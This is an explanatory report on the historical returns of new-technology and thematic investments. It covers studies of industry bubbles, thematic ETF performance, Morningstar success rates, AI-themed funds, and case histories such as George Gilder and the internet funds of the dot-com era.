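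An investor who switched from railroad stocks to airline stocks in 1934, when the airline record starts, would have had about a ninth as much money by the end of 2014 as one who kept the railroad stocks. An investor who switched to trucking and bus stocks in 1926 would have had about a sixth as much. Both would have acted on a correct forecast, since trucks, cars and planes took most of the railroads' traffic.

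For several decades, share prices seemed to support those forecasts. Railroads trailed the market badly until the early 1970s, and Penn Central's failure in 1970 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. A study ending that year would have shown that railroads were a poor investment. But their shares became so cheap that deregulation, mergers and higher productivity could then produce excellent returns.

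Dimson and his co-authors also ran a test that doesn't depend on picking famous cases. At the start of each year from 1900 to 2014, they sorted American and British industries into fifths by valuation, using dividend yield or the ratio of book value to market price, and tracked each fifth's returns. Cheap industries returned more than expensive ones in both countries, and differences in risk did not explain the gap. Newer, faster-growing industries tend to be in the expensive group. But when they sorted industries by the previous year's return instead, the best performers tended to keep doing better than the rest, so avoiding an industry just because it had recently risen would have been a mistake.

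### American technology shares

Technology shares are the best counterexample to the idea that new industries are bad investments. UBS's *A look back in history to navigate uncertain markets* (2026), which draws on the latest Yearbook, reports that they returned 14.1% a year over the 29 years to the end of 2025, against 10.0% for the American market. At those rates, a dollar grows to about $46 in technology shares and $16 in the market. Even someone who bought technology shares in March 2000, at the top of the internet boom, would now be ahead of the market.

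That buyer needed a lot of patience. Technology shares rose ninefold in the five years to March 2000, then lost 82% over the next two and a half years. According to Credit Suisse, anyone who bought between January and September 2000 was still losing money at the end of 2014. Over the 20 years from 1995, the sector returned 10.5% a year, against 9.9% for the market. Most of today's large lead has therefore built up since 2014.

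Technology shares would have to lose about 65% relative to the market to wipe out the lead of an investor who has held them since 1997. They lost about that much relative to the market in the internet crash. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, puts the fall in the broader S&P 500 after March 2000 at 48%, while technology shares fell 82%. The 29-year record is still very good, but it is measured at a high point.

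### How a sector can gain while most of its companies fail

Most internet companies of the late 1990s lost their investors' money. Goldfarb and Kirsch, two business historians, cite an index of 400 dot-com shares that rose tenfold between the end of 1997 and March 2000, then fell 80% over the next nine months. Shares in the online toy shop eToys fell from $86 in February 2000 to nine cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

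The technology index recovered but most dot-com companies did not, partly because they were different sets of companies. The index covers hardware and software, so it included established companies such as Microsoft and Apple, while an online toy shop would normally count as a retailer. An investor who was right about the internet but held only dot-com companies owned little of what later recovered.

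The index holds each company in proportion to its market value and adds new companies as they list. Suppose a sector has ten companies worth $100 each, and an investor buys all ten for $1,000. Eight fail, one is still worth $100, and one grows to $500. The investor has $600, a loss of 40%, and most of that money is now in the winner without any shares being sold. An investor who had bought only the other nine companies would have $100 left from $900.

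Now a new company lists at $400. An investor who follows the index sells 40% of the old holdings to buy it, while an investor with a fixed basket does nothing. If the new company triples in price and the old companies' prices don't change, the index investor has $1,080 and the basket is still worth $600. If the new company fails, the index investor has only $360.

Adding newcomers can therefore hurt returns as well as help them, and in the broad American market it has often hurt. Between 1957 and 2003, 917 companies joined the S&P 500. The economist Jeremy Siegel, whose work the 2015 Yearbook describes, found that an investor who kept only the original members would have earned more, with less risk, than one who held the updated index. He attributes this to investors overpaying for what is new. His comparison ends soon after the technology crash, which makes the older companies look better.

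Data on initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public, support the same conclusion. Across 7,793 American offerings from 1980 to 2012, buyers at the issue price gained an average of 17.9% on the first day, but the shares then lagged the market by 18.6% over three years. In Britain, a strategy of investing in companies listed for more than 20 years made about three times as much money between 1980 and 2014 as one of investing in companies listed for three years or less. New industries supply many of these new listings. A sector index can do well despite their poor average return when a few of its members do extraordinarily well, as a few technology companies have.

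### How few companies create most of the wealth

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder 2026) covers all 29,754 common stocks in the main American database from 1926 to 2025. The average stock returned more than 30,000% over its life on the market, but the median stock lost 6.9%. A stock can't lose more than 100%, but its gains have no limit, so a few very large winners raised the average far above the median.

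Bessembinder also measures, in dollars, how much richer a company's shareholders ended up than if they had held government bills. By this measure, 59% of companies left their shareholders worse off. The net gain across all companies was $91 trillion, and 46 companies produced half of it. The top 1,082 companies, or 3.7%, account for the whole gain, since the rest together did no better than bills.

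An investor who picked 20 companies at random from Bessembinder's list would have a 47% chance of missing all 1,082 and only a 3% chance of holding any of the 46. Fund managers don't choose at random, but a fund that holds only a handful of companies in a promising industry depends heavily on choosing well.

The companies with the largest dollar gains are new-technology companies. Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon account for 21% of the $91 trillion, and W. P. Carey School of Business' *Best investments over the last 100 years?* (2026) answers its title question with "Almost all are tech companies". The ranking by return on each dollar invested is quite different. Altria, the tobacco company, was the best stock of the century and turned a dollar into $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells crushed stone, turned one into about $500,000. The 30 best stocks on this ranking returned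 about 13% a year, and they ranked so high mostly because they were listed for so long, an average of 94 years.

The ranking by dollars favours companies that are very large now, because it adds up the gains of all shareholders, including those who bought last year. It also changes quickly. More than half of the $91 trillion arose between 2017 and 2025, and Exxon Mobil ranked first when Bessembinder made the same calculation for 1926 to 2016.

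### What happens after a steep rise

People who invest on a technology forecast usually do so after prices have already risen. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) examines what normally follows such a rise, using data on every American industry from 1926 to 2014. The title refers to Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient market hypothesis. Fama defines a bubble as an irrational price rise that implies a predictable strong fall, and doubts that anyone can identify one in advance.

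The study counted a run-up whenever an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. It also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from earlier falls. A crash meant a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the following two years. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 crashed.

On average, the 40 industries gained 7% in the year after the run-up was first visible, but after two years they had gained nothing. The market also gained nothing over those two years, returning about ten percentage points less than government bills. The industries that crashed had lost an average of 42% after two years, while the others had gained 46%. In 31 other countries, 53 of 107 run-ups crashed, and average returns again matched the local market.

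Fama was right about average returns, but the chance of a crash was much higher than usual and grew with the size of the price rise.

| Rise over the previous two years | Share that crashed, US | Share that crashed, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All industries at all times | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Average returns were also poor after rises of 150% or more. The 15 American cases trailed the market by about 10% over two years, although with so few cases this could be chance.

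These odds are hard to trade on. In the 21 industries that did crash, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking about half a year after the run-up first showed. Anyone who bet against these industries immediately would have faced large losses before the crash. Other industries didn't crash soon enough for such a bet to succeed. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

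Greenwood and colleagues also found that run-ups that ended in a crash tended to have sharper increases in volatility, more new share issues, faster acceleration near the end, and larger gains among newer companies than older ones. Several of these traits also helped predict returns, which is at odds with Pastor and Veronesi's argument that such episodes are recognisable only afterwards. In the American data, growth in the industry's sales did not help distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. This is an uncomfortable result for someone with a technology forecast, because such forecasts usually predict fast-growing sales.

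### Innovations with and without bubbles

Some of the run-ups on the list, such as those in coal and precious metals, did not come from a new technology, and some new technologies never had a run-up. Most histories of bubbles examine only the bubbles, which makes it impossible to say what caused them. Goldfarb and Kirsch instead studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, whether or not investors had speculated on them, and read the press coverage and financial history of each.

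Many new industries had no bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch found a boom and bust in radio shares, milder ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, although it dramatically improved the health of children with diabetes. Polyester and the laser had none either. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio manufacturer and broadcaster, rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. With dividends included, they did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s, when the company was making most of its money from television.

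Goldfarb and Kirsch use these histories to identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely: it is unclear who will profit from the innovation, investors can buy companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it, a simple story leads many people to the same belief, and many of the buyers are new to investing.

One comparison holds the technology constant. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps, and wealthy local business people financed the company behind them privately and mostly kept their shares. When a British company brought the same system to London in 1882, the public could buy shares in it and its offshoots on an exchange that listed small companies and gave traders two weeks to pay. A bubble followed, and in May the British company lost £600,000 of market value in three days. The lamps amazed people in both cities, but small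 investors could easily act on their enthusiasm only in London.

Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory is partly circular, because they call a boom and bust a "bubble" only if novice investors and a clear story were present, and then name novices and stories among the causes. They also applied the theory to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays, to guard against fitting it to the cases they began with.

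Definitions also explain why researchers disagree about how common bubbles are. Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, found bubbles in 73% of 51 major innovations from 1825 to 2000. They defined a bubble as a rapid rise and fall in the shares of the company that brought the innovation to market, regardless of who was buying. These companies typically raised new money from shareholders during the bubble, as companies did before crashes in the industries Greenwood and colleagues studied. Neither study shows what long-term holders earned, because a share can rise, crash and still be a good investment for someone who bought early.

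### How far to trust the records

The number of independent cases is much smaller than the number of data points. Of the 40 American run-ups, four belong to the boom of the late 1920s (cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities) and four to the internet boom. Counting whole technological revolutions gives even fewer cases. The economic historian Carlota Perez identifies five since 1771, and the share-price data that the finance professor Harry Mamaysky matched to them for Advisor Perspectives begin in the 1870s, so they cover the start of only three. Mamaysky notes that the market crashes associated with cars and computing occurred about 20 and 30 years, respectively, after those eras began, but three or five cases are too few to support a general rule about timing.

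Old records also overrepresent survivors. The 15 American industries with data back to 1900 all existed then and lasted, so the list leaves out industries that vanished or arrived later. Campbell had dividend data for only 39 of the 64 railways listed at the start of 1843, and the main index leaves out the lines that investors rushed to finance during the mania. The British government nationalised the railways, steel and much else after the Second World War, which ended their price records.

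Choosing an industry because it is large today creates the opposite bias. Researchers compare technology with the market since 1997 because technology did well. An investor in 1997 could not have known which new industry people would be asking about in 2026, and might have preferred biotechnology or telecommunications.

### Does new technology always disappoint investors?

New industries have not always been poor investments. American technology shares have beaten the market over 29 years, and British railway shares gave a reasonable return to investors who held them through two crashes.

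"Usually" is harder to judge, and the answer changes with the date of the study. London Business School's 2015 press release for the Yearbook was headlined *Established industries often beat new technology*. In 2026 the same three researchers stressed that new technologies do not always produce bubbles, and that bubbles need not mean weak long-term returns. The history of canals and railroads had not changed in between, but technology shares had risen a great deal. Both times, they advised investors to shun neither new industries nor old ones.

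The claim is better supported for particular ways of buying. Newly listed companies have lagged the market on average in America and Britain, across thousands of cases, and expensive industries have returned less than cheap ones over more than a century. These findings rest on far more evidence than any comparison of railways with the internet. They apply to a fund that buys young, fashionable companies at high prices, whether or not its forecast about the technology is correct.

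## Studies of whole populations of thematic funds

As a group, thematic funds have trailed the market, especially in their first few years. A fair count has to include closed funds, because funds that lose their investors' money often shut down and drop out of published rankings. In American data, nearly all of the shortfall comes from funds launched after the shares they hold had already risen steeply.

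### Returns in the first five years

*Competition for Attention in the ETF Space* (Ben-David, Franzoni and colleagues, 2022) covers nearly every index-tracking ETF that invested in American shares between 1993 and 2019, 1,007 funds in all. It excludes funds that borrow or bet against the market, and funds whose managers choose the shares themselves, such as ARK's technology funds.

The study sorted these funds into two groups. The 508 broad-based funds follow the whole market or a wide slice of it, and most are "smart-beta" funds, which weight companies by something other than size. Of the 499 specialised funds, 404 hold a single sector or industry and 95 hold several industries linked by a theme such as clean energy or artificial intelligence. The median specialised fund held 56 companies, against 263 for the median broad-based fund.

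Funds launched in different years faced different market conditions, so a simple average of their results would mix the effect of a fund's age with the effect of those conditions. To separate the two, Ben-David and colleagues built 60 model portfolios for each group. In every month from 2000 to 2019, the first portfolio held the funds that were exactly one month old, the second held those that were two months old, and so on up to 60 months. The portfolios gave larger funds more weight.

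For each portfolio they estimated the monthly alpha, after allowing for exposure to the market as a whole, small companies, cheap companies and recent winners. The 60 alphas add up to the shortfall over a fund's first five years, which was about 30% for specialised funds. Broad-based funds lagged only slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

The table gives monthly averages from the same data, in percentage points. The six-exposure version also adjusts for how profitable companies are and how fast they expand.

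| Age of fund and measure | Specialised funds | Broad-based funds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five years: return above government bills | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Up to five years: alpha, four exposures | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| Up to five years: alpha, six exposures | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| Over five years: return above government bills | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Over five years: alpha, four exposures | −0.12 | −0.03 |

The 30% figure is a simple sum of monthly shortfalls. With compounding, a fund that trails by 0.49% every month is about 26% behind after five years. The figure also doesn't mean that investors lost 30% of their money. New specialised funds earned about as much as government bills, so their investors earned no extra return for the risk of holding shares.

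Older specialised funds did much better. After the first five years their shortfall was about 1.4% a year, which could also be chance.

Leaving out closed funds would have hidden much of this. An earlier study by Brightman, Li and Liu found roughly flat returns after launch. Ben-David and colleagues repeated that work and traced the difference partly to the earlier sample, which included only funds that still existed three years after launch. The sample also ended in 2011, before many of the specialised funds appeared.

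### Fees, insurance or price

Fees explain little of the gap in alpha between specialised and broad-based funds, which was about three points a year across funds of all ages. The average specialised fund charged 0.54% a year and the average broad-based fund 0.39%, a difference of only 0.15 points. The same pattern appears in the indexes that the funds follow, which charge no fees.

Investors may also knowingly accept poor returns because they use specialised funds as insurance. For example, a worker whose job is at risk from automation might hold a robotics fund, accepting a small loss each year in exchange for a gain if robots replace workers. If many people wanted such insurance, shares that tend to move in the opposite direction from specialised funds should pay unusually high returns, since holding them would add to the risk people want to insure against. Ben-David and colleagues sorted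 American shares by how closely they moved with specialised funds and found no such extra return.

People who buy insurance also keep it when it doesn't pay out, but investors left specialised funds. Just after launch, about 92% of specialised funds were taking in more money than they paid out, compared with 85% of broad-based funds, but the specialised funds' share then fell faster. They were also more likely to close at every age. This evidence is indirect, because nobody could observe the risks individual investors faced, but it fits the explanation that investors were disappointed much better than the explanation that they bought the funds as insurance.

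The remaining explanation is that the shares were too expensive at launch. In the two years before a launch, the shares that a specialised fund would hold beat the market by about 1.0% a month, compared with 0.7% for those in a broad-based fund. The specialised funds' shares were priced at an average of 30 times yearly sales, compared with nine times for the broad-based funds' shares, though the gap in price relative to book value was small (3.1 against 2.9). The specialised funds' shares also received more press coverage, and it was more favourable. Within a year of launch, press sentiment and price relative to book value had fallen back.

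Stock analysts made the same mistake as the funds' buyers. Their forecasts of long-term profit growth for these companies rose before the launch and fell afterwards, and actual growth was well below their forecasts. The number of users holding the shares on the trading app Robinhood also peaked just before the launch.

The most informative test splits the specialised funds in half by how well the shares they held had done before launch. Over their first five years, funds with the larger run-ups had an alpha of −0.57% a month, while those with the smaller run-ups had an alpha of zero. A similar split by press sentiment gives a smaller difference, −0.48% against −0.36%, so past returns matter more than publicity. Both splits come from the sample that suggested the idea, and nobody has yet repeated them on funds launched since 2019.

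Fund companies have an incentive to launch funds at a bad time for investors. They can bring a new ETF to market in as little as 75 days, which lets them launch while a theme is still popular. Specialised funds held 18% of the money in American share ETFs at the end of 2019 but earned about 35% of the fees. Their investors cared little about cost and a great deal about recent performance, so a fund company gains most by offering funds in whatever has just gone up.

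### Morningstar's success rates

The fund-research company Morningstar measures the same problem more simply. It takes all the thematic funds that existed at the start of a period and calculates what share both survived to the end and beat an index of global shares. According to its *Global Thematic Funds Landscape 2024*, 60% of the thematic funds available in mid-2009 had closed by mid-2024, and only 9% had survived and beaten the index. Fewer than one in four of the surviving funds therefore beat the index.

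The rates depend heavily on the period. The table also draws on three Morningstar reports: *Global Thematic Fund Landscape* (2020), *Global Thematic Funds Landscape 2022* (Choy, Dutt and colleagues, 2022) and *Global Thematic Fund Landscape 2025* (Lamont, 2025).

| Period | Where the funds are based | Survived and beat global shares | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years to end of 2019 | Worldwide | About 11% | Morningstar |
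| 3 years to end of 2021 | Worldwide | More than half | Choy and colleagues |
| 5 years to end of 2021 | Worldwide | 39% | Choy and colleagues |
| 10 years to end of 2021 | United States | 22% | Choy and colleagues |
| 15 years to end of 2021 | Worldwide | About 10% | Choy and colleagues |
| 1 year to June 2024 | Worldwide | 18% | Morningstar |
| 3 years to June 2024 | Worldwide | About 5% | Morningstar |
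| 3 years to June 2024 | United States | 9% | Morningstar |
| 15 years to June 2024 | Worldwide | 9% | Morningstar |
| 15 years to June 2024 | Europe | 5% | Morningstar |
| Longer periods to September 2025 | Worldwide | Under 10% | Lamont |
| Longer periods to September 2025 | Canada | None | Lamont |

The three-year rate fell from more than half to one in twenty in two and a half years because the periods measured were different, not because the funds had suddenly become worse. The three years to the end of 2021 contained the boom that followed the first months of the pandemic, and the three years to June 2024 contained the crash after it. An investor who looked only at three-year results would have found thematic funds most attractive at the worst time to buy them. The 15-year rate barely moved between those dates, so it is the better guide to how these funds usually perform.

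The 9% success rate is low, but most funds do badly on tests like this. For actively managed equity funds of all kinds in Europe, Morningstar (2026) puts the success rate at 20.3% over the three years to June 2026, 15.2% over five years and 11.9% over ten. The rate for thematic funds worldwide was about 16% over the five years to June 2024. In the United States, Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026) found that 38% of actively managed funds survived and beat comparable index funds in 2025. The periods and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but thematic funds don't look much worse than ordinary stock-picking funds.

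A 50% success rate is also too much to expect from well-run funds. The index pays no fees, so a cheap fund that copied it perfectly would trail it by the fee and count as a failure every time. Bessembinder found that a few companies create most of the stock market's wealth. A fund that holds only 50 companies will usually miss some of them, so fewer than half of such funds should beat the market even if every share is fairly priced.

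The measure also counts a fund that trails the index by 0.1% the same as one that loses 80% of its investors' money. Ben-David and colleagues' alphas are therefore a better guide to how much investors lost, while Morningstar's rates are more useful for judging the odds of choosing a fund that turns out well.

Morningstar's counts are less exact than they appear. Choy and colleagues put thematic funds' assets at $806 billion at the end of 2021, while the 2024 edition put the peak around that date at $892 billion. Choy and colleagues also reported that more than three quarters of thematic funds had closed over 15 years. About a year later, Morningstar (2023) reported that half had closed, and the 2024 edition reported 60%. The starting years differ a little, but the list of funds has clearly changed as well. The difference between a 5% and a 10% success rate may therefore mean little, but the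 difference between 10% and 50% is certainly meaningful.

Some long-lived funds also leave the category. In 1948, when Americans owned about a million television sets, a Chicago firm launched The Television Fund. It became the Television-Electronics Fund in 1950, and a later owner renamed it Kemper Technology. American Funds New Economy began in 1983 as a bet on the shift from manufacturing to services, and it has broadened so much that Morningstar no longer counts it as thematic. Funds that adapt like this may be among the better ones, which would make the success rates slightly too low.

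### Fees, closures and growth shares

Morningstar gives fees a larger role than Ben-David and colleagues do, and both can be right. A fee of 0.57% a year, the median for American specialised ETFs, takes about 3% of investors' money over five years. That is a small part of the 26% shortfall over the same period, but on a pass-or-fail test it is enough to fail a fund that would otherwise match the index. Many European thematic funds have managers who pick the shares, and these funds charge more than index funds.

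Fees do not fully explain the poor record of thematic funds in Canada. Actively managed thematic funds are cheaper there than other actively managed funds, because many are low-cost ETFs, but Lamont found that none had both survived and beaten global shares over the longer periods. The Canadian market is tiny, so this result depends on a handful of funds.

Closures lower the success rate because a closed fund can't count as a success. Closing a fund doesn't in itself lose investors money, since they receive the value of their holdings on the closing date. But funds close after investors have left and prices have fallen, so anyone still in the fund gets cash when prices are low and has to buy back in to benefit from a recovery. Only five of the 50 internet funds launched during the dot-com boom are still open, so most of their investors could not hold on until technology shares recovered.

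In 2023 Morningstar reported that about two thirds of the thematic funds on sale ten years earlier were still open, a better survival rate than that of share funds in general. Thematic funds had seen strong returns and large inflows just before the count, and Morningstar warned that their survival rate might look worse after a long bad spell. In the first half of 2024, by Morningstar's count, more American thematic funds closed than opened, for the first time since 2008.

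Thematic funds also lean towards growth shares, which are priced highly because investors expect the companies to grow fast. Choy and colleagues classed 72% of thematic funds as leaning towards growth at the end of 2021, and 6% as leaning towards value, meaning cheap shares. By September 2025 the figures were 61% and 10%.

This lean accounts for part of the poor record. Specialised ETFs in Ben-David and colleagues' data held many fast-expanding, unprofitable companies, which have tended to earn low returns. Adjusting for this cuts the monthly shortfall of new specialised funds from 0.49% to 0.34%. For specialised funds of all ages, the shortfall drops from 0.27% to 0.12%, and the remaining 0.12% could be chance.

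Someone judging whether theme-pickers have skill should subtract the effect of the funds' lean toward growth shares, because an investor could get the same exposure elsewhere, but that effect belongs in any measure of what happened to the money. The lean also explains why success rates swing so widely. When growth shares do well, as they did up to 2021, most thematic funds look successful, whatever their theme.

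### Investors who arrive late

A fund's published return is the return on money that stays in the fund throughout, which most investors' money doesn't. Suppose a fund starts with $100 million and doubles in its first year. The gain attracts another $300 million, and the fund then falls 40%. Its published return over the two years is +20%, but investors put in $400 million and have $300 million left, a loss of 25%. A money-weighted return weights each period by how much money was in the fund, so it is lower than the published return when investors add a lot of money just before a fall.

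Thematic funds are unusually exposed to this because their investors chase performance more than investors in broad-based funds do. In Ben-David and colleagues' data, a month of good returns drew more new money into specialised funds than into broad-based ones. From 2010 to 2019, investors in specialised funds did not measurably react to fees.

Morningstar's totals allow an estimate of what late buying cost investors. From March 2020 to the end of 2021, investors added a net $360 billion to thematic funds worldwide, and the funds' assets more than tripled to $892 billion. Assets must therefore have started below $300 billion, so investment gains were at least $235 billion. By June 2024 assets had fallen to $562 billion, although investors had withdrawn only a net $43 billion. Most of the other $287 billion decline came from investment losses. In dollars, the crash cost investors about as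 much as the boom had earned them, or somewhat more. The estimate is rough because exchange rates and changes to the list of funds also affect the totals. The global stock market was higher at the end of the period than at the beginning, so breaking even was a poor result.

Launches followed the same pattern. Choy and colleagues counted 271 thematic fund launches worldwide in 2020, a record at the time, and 589 in 2021. In Europe, launches had also peaked just before the dot-com crash and the global financial crisis. Investors therefore had more thematic funds to choose from just before those funds did badly.

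### AI-themed funds

AI funds were drawing money again by 2025. Lamont found that in the year to September 2025, AI and big data funds took in more new money than any other theme in the United States. Worldwide, security was the only theme with stronger inflows. Total assets in thematic funds reached $779 billion, their highest in three years. Demand for electricity to run AI also drew money into nuclear-power funds in every region.

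*Thematic Investing* (Kumar and Samani, 2026), by two analysts at Morningstar's index business, has the most recent figures on how such themes performed. It compared 13 Morningstar thematic indexes with a global share index. Nine did better than the global index and four did worse. In the seven months after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, the index for big data and analytics rose 33%, cloud computing 36% and nanotechnology 37%.

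An investor who spread money equally across all 13 themes from March 2020 to December 2025 would have earned 23.6% a year, against 19.8% for the global index. But the themes' returns varied about 30% more than the index's, and their worst fall was 34%, against 26%. An investor who held the global index with enough borrowed money to match the themes' risk would have earned about one percentage point a year more than the themes did.

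Unlike funds, these indexes charge no fees and never close for lack of customers. The 13 themes don't include cannabis. The starting date, March 2020, falls near the bottom of the pandemic crash, which raises the measured returns of shares that swing more than the market. Morningstar also sells licences to use its indexes. Even so, these nine themes beat the market, on average by enough to cover an ordinary fee, which counts against any claim that buying a theme always ends badly.

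No theme ranked in the top three in more than one of the periods that Kumar and Samani examined, so an investor who bought the winners of one period would have missed those of the next. Green technology, new forms of transport and financial technology led the rebound of 2020. Health care, energy transition and food innovation held up best in the crash of 2022, and nanotechnology, cloud computing and big data led the early AI boom.

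Returns over the past few months were a better guide. A rule that moved into the three themes with the best recent returns every quarter earned 30.5% a year, although it replaced its holdings more than two and a half times a year, and trading costs would have reduced the gain. A rule that bought the three themes whose shares looked cheapest by Morningstar's estimates of fair value earned only 18.9%, less than the global index. The first rule's success is compatible with the evidence that launching after a run-up leads to poor returns, because shares can keep rising for a few months and still do badly over several years. The rule used only a few months of returns and sold as soon as a theme lost momentum, while Ben-David and colleagues followed funds for five years after rises that had built up over two or more years.

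A fair test of AI-themed funds needs a second comparison besides the global index, because a fund full of large American technology companies can beat that index fairly easily when those companies lead the market. Lamont attributes much of the growth in AI funds to the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, which already make up a large part of any global index. So an AI fund may add little beyond a heavier bet on companies that ordinary index investors already own.

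Semiconductor shares are the harder comparison, because buying chipmakers is the simplest way to bet on the building of AI. The manager of a fund that beat the market but trailed an index of chipmakers would have been right about AI but chosen the wrong companies. Morningstar counts chip funds as sector funds and leaves them out of its thematic figures, while Ben-David and colleagues would class them as specialised and so include them.

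AI funds also have a short track record. A fund launched in mid-2023, after the first AI rally, will not complete its first five years until mid-2028. The shortfall that Ben-David and colleagues measured built up over a fund's first five years, so good returns up to 2025 don't yet show that AI funds have avoided it.

### What the fund averages can support

Ben-David and colleagues' average covers very different bets. Only 95 of their 499 specialised funds followed a theme that crosses industries, though they found that these thematic funds, taken separately, also lagged. The funds launched in 2019 included some for cannabis, cybersecurity and video games. The average shows how buyers of fashionable funds have fared, but it does not separate themes that lasted from those that faded.

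Canadian cannabis funds show that a correct forecast can still lead to a bad investment. Canada legalised recreational cannabis in October 2018, as investors had expected, and by then cannabis funds held more than 60% of the money in Canadian thematic funds. But investors had also paid for the prospect of legalisation worldwide. When other large markets, above all the United States, did not follow as quickly as they had hoped, prices collapsed. By September 2025 cannabis funds held 1.4% of the money in Canadian thematic funds.

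There are also fewer independent cases than funds. Fund companies launched large batches of specialised ETFs in 2006 and 2011, and funds launched together tend to rise and fall together. Ben-David and colleagues' method partly accounts for this by combining all funds of the same age into one portfolio each month. But their data cover only two decades, which began with the collapse of the internet boom and ended before the AI boom.

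None of these studies tests whether a fund's forecast about its technology came true. The evidence shows that analysts overestimated profits on average, which can happen even when a technology succeeds. Poor fund returns are therefore no reason to think that a technology will fail, or that AI will arrive later than its supporters expect.

The results support a warning about price and timing. As a group, new funds holding shares that had already soared went on to lose about 0.57% a month against the market, after allowing for risk, while other new funds lost nothing. An investor with a strong belief about AI can check which group a fund resembles without settling any argument about timelines.

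## Case histories: the internet, genomics and clean energy

Individual cases can show whether the forecasts behind themed funds came true, which averages across hundreds of funds don't. Internet traffic, gene sequencing and solar power all grew enormously after investors became excited about them, yet people who bought the themed shares near the peak lost most of their money. The causes of these losses differed.

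### George Gilder and the fibre-optic boom

George Gilder, who wrongly expected online learning to put Harvard out of business, made much better forecasts about the network itself. Gilder was a political writer who taught himself physics in middle age, and from 1996 he published a monthly newsletter on telecommunications, the *Gilder Technology Report*. It grew to more than 70,000 subscribers, each paying $295 a year (Rivlin 2002, *The Madness of King George*).

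Gilder's central forecast was that fibre-optic cable would make bandwidth, the amount of data a network can carry, almost unlimited. In 1998 he predicted that the world's bandwidth would double about every four months, and by mid-2000 he had changed this to every six months. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, put the real figure at about twelve months, and Probe Research, a firm that studied internet traffic, agreed. Gilder was right that bandwidth would grow, but he badly overestimated the pace. Over four years, doubling every twelve months multiplies bandwidth by 16, every six months by 256, and every four months by 4,096.

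Gilder also won two technical arguments. Telephone companies resisted sending many wavelengths of light down a single fibre, but later adopted the technique. By 2002, a third of American mobile phones used the method he favoured for sharing radio spectrum.

The newsletter's back page listed companies that had embraced these technologies. The list soared in 1999, then lost 75% of its value between the start of 2000 and early 2002. In *What happened to tech's biggest fan*, Futrelle (2002) followed the nine "stars" named in Gilder's September 2000 book *Telecosm*. By April 2002 the best of them, the chip designer Qualcomm, had fallen 34%, and the worst, the cable company Global Crossing, had fallen 99%. An investor who put equal sums into all nine would have lost 82%. Early subscribers did far better, because Qualcomm was still up more than 800% from Gilder's first mention of it in 1996.

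The general fall in technology shares accounts for most of the loss, but not all of it. A hostile column in Capitalism Magazine, *George Gilder Shouldn't Blame His Bungle on the Government* (2001), compared the list with the Nasdaq index. The list lost 44% in 2000 and another 33% by August 2001, for a combined loss of 62%. The Nasdaq lost 39% and then 16%, for a combined loss of 49%.

Gilder favoured companies that built networks, and many of them built too much. Schmidt told Rivlin that Gilder's mistake was to think abundance is good for investors, when "surplus means cutthroat price competition". This is the problem Nordhaus described, in which users rather than shareholders receive most of the value. Debt made the problem worse, because a company that borrows on the assumption that demand will double three times a year still owes the interest if demand doubles only once. Global Crossing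 borrowed billions of dollars through high-risk bonds to lay undersea cables, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Gilder blamed high interest rates and falling prices for the bankruptcies, while Rivlin put more weight on the lack of demand. Gilder avoided owning most of the shares he wrote about, but he did own shares in Global Crossing, and he lost his fortune.

Gilder's influence also raised the price his readers paid, since a share could jump by more than 50% within an hour of a newsletter's release. Half the subscribers had joined close to the market's peak. Gilder told Rivlin that in early 2000 he advised members of his online forum to sell half their holdings, but he never printed the advice in the newsletter, because he feared causing a crash and enraging new subscribers.

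### Internet funds

Most internet funds opened late in the boom. The Christian Science Monitor's *Internet funds* counted only four at the start of 1999, and CNN/Money (2002) counted 43 at the height of the bubble. Merrill Lynch promoted its Internet Strategies fund at a rally nine days before the Nasdaq peaked, according to Morningstar's *The worst fund launches of the '00s*. The fund raised more than $1 billion. About a year later it had lost 71%, and Merrill announced that it would close the fund (Klein 2001, *Merrill Retires Tech Fund*).

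The table compares three examples with a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The yearly returns come from ThinkAdvisor's *Paul Cook of Munder NetNet* (2002) for the Munder fund, Financial Planning's *Where are they now* for the Jacob fund, CNN/Money for the average technology fund, and the data site Total Real Returns for the S&P 500 fund.

| Fund | Years held | Return | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|---|
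| Munder NetNet | 1998–2001 | +29% | +23% |
| Munder NetNet | 2000–2001 | −76% | −20% |
| Average technology fund | 1999–2001 | −2% | −4% |
| Average technology fund | 2000–2001 | −58% | −20% |
| Jacob Internet Fund | 2000–2001 | −91% | −20% |

The two Munder rows are for the same fund with different starting dates. An investor who bought at the start of 1998 was slightly ahead of the market four years later, even after the crash. One who bought two years later lost three quarters of the money, despite having much better evidence by then that the internet would matter. The difference was the price. (The rows for the average fund are approximate, because funds that closed drop out of such averages.)

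The Jacob fund's manager, Ryan Jacob, had previously run one of the most successful internet funds of the boom. By October 2002, investors in the Jacob fund had lost about 95% since the start of 2000, and the fund had shrunk from about $200 million to $10 million. It survived, and Kiplinger's *Tech Fund on Its Toes* later reported that it had returned 15% a year over five years, beating the S&P 500 by 13 percentage points a year. That is an excellent record for anyone who bought after most of the crash, but investors who had lost 95% needed their remaining money to grow twentyfold to break even.

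### Holding on for 25 years

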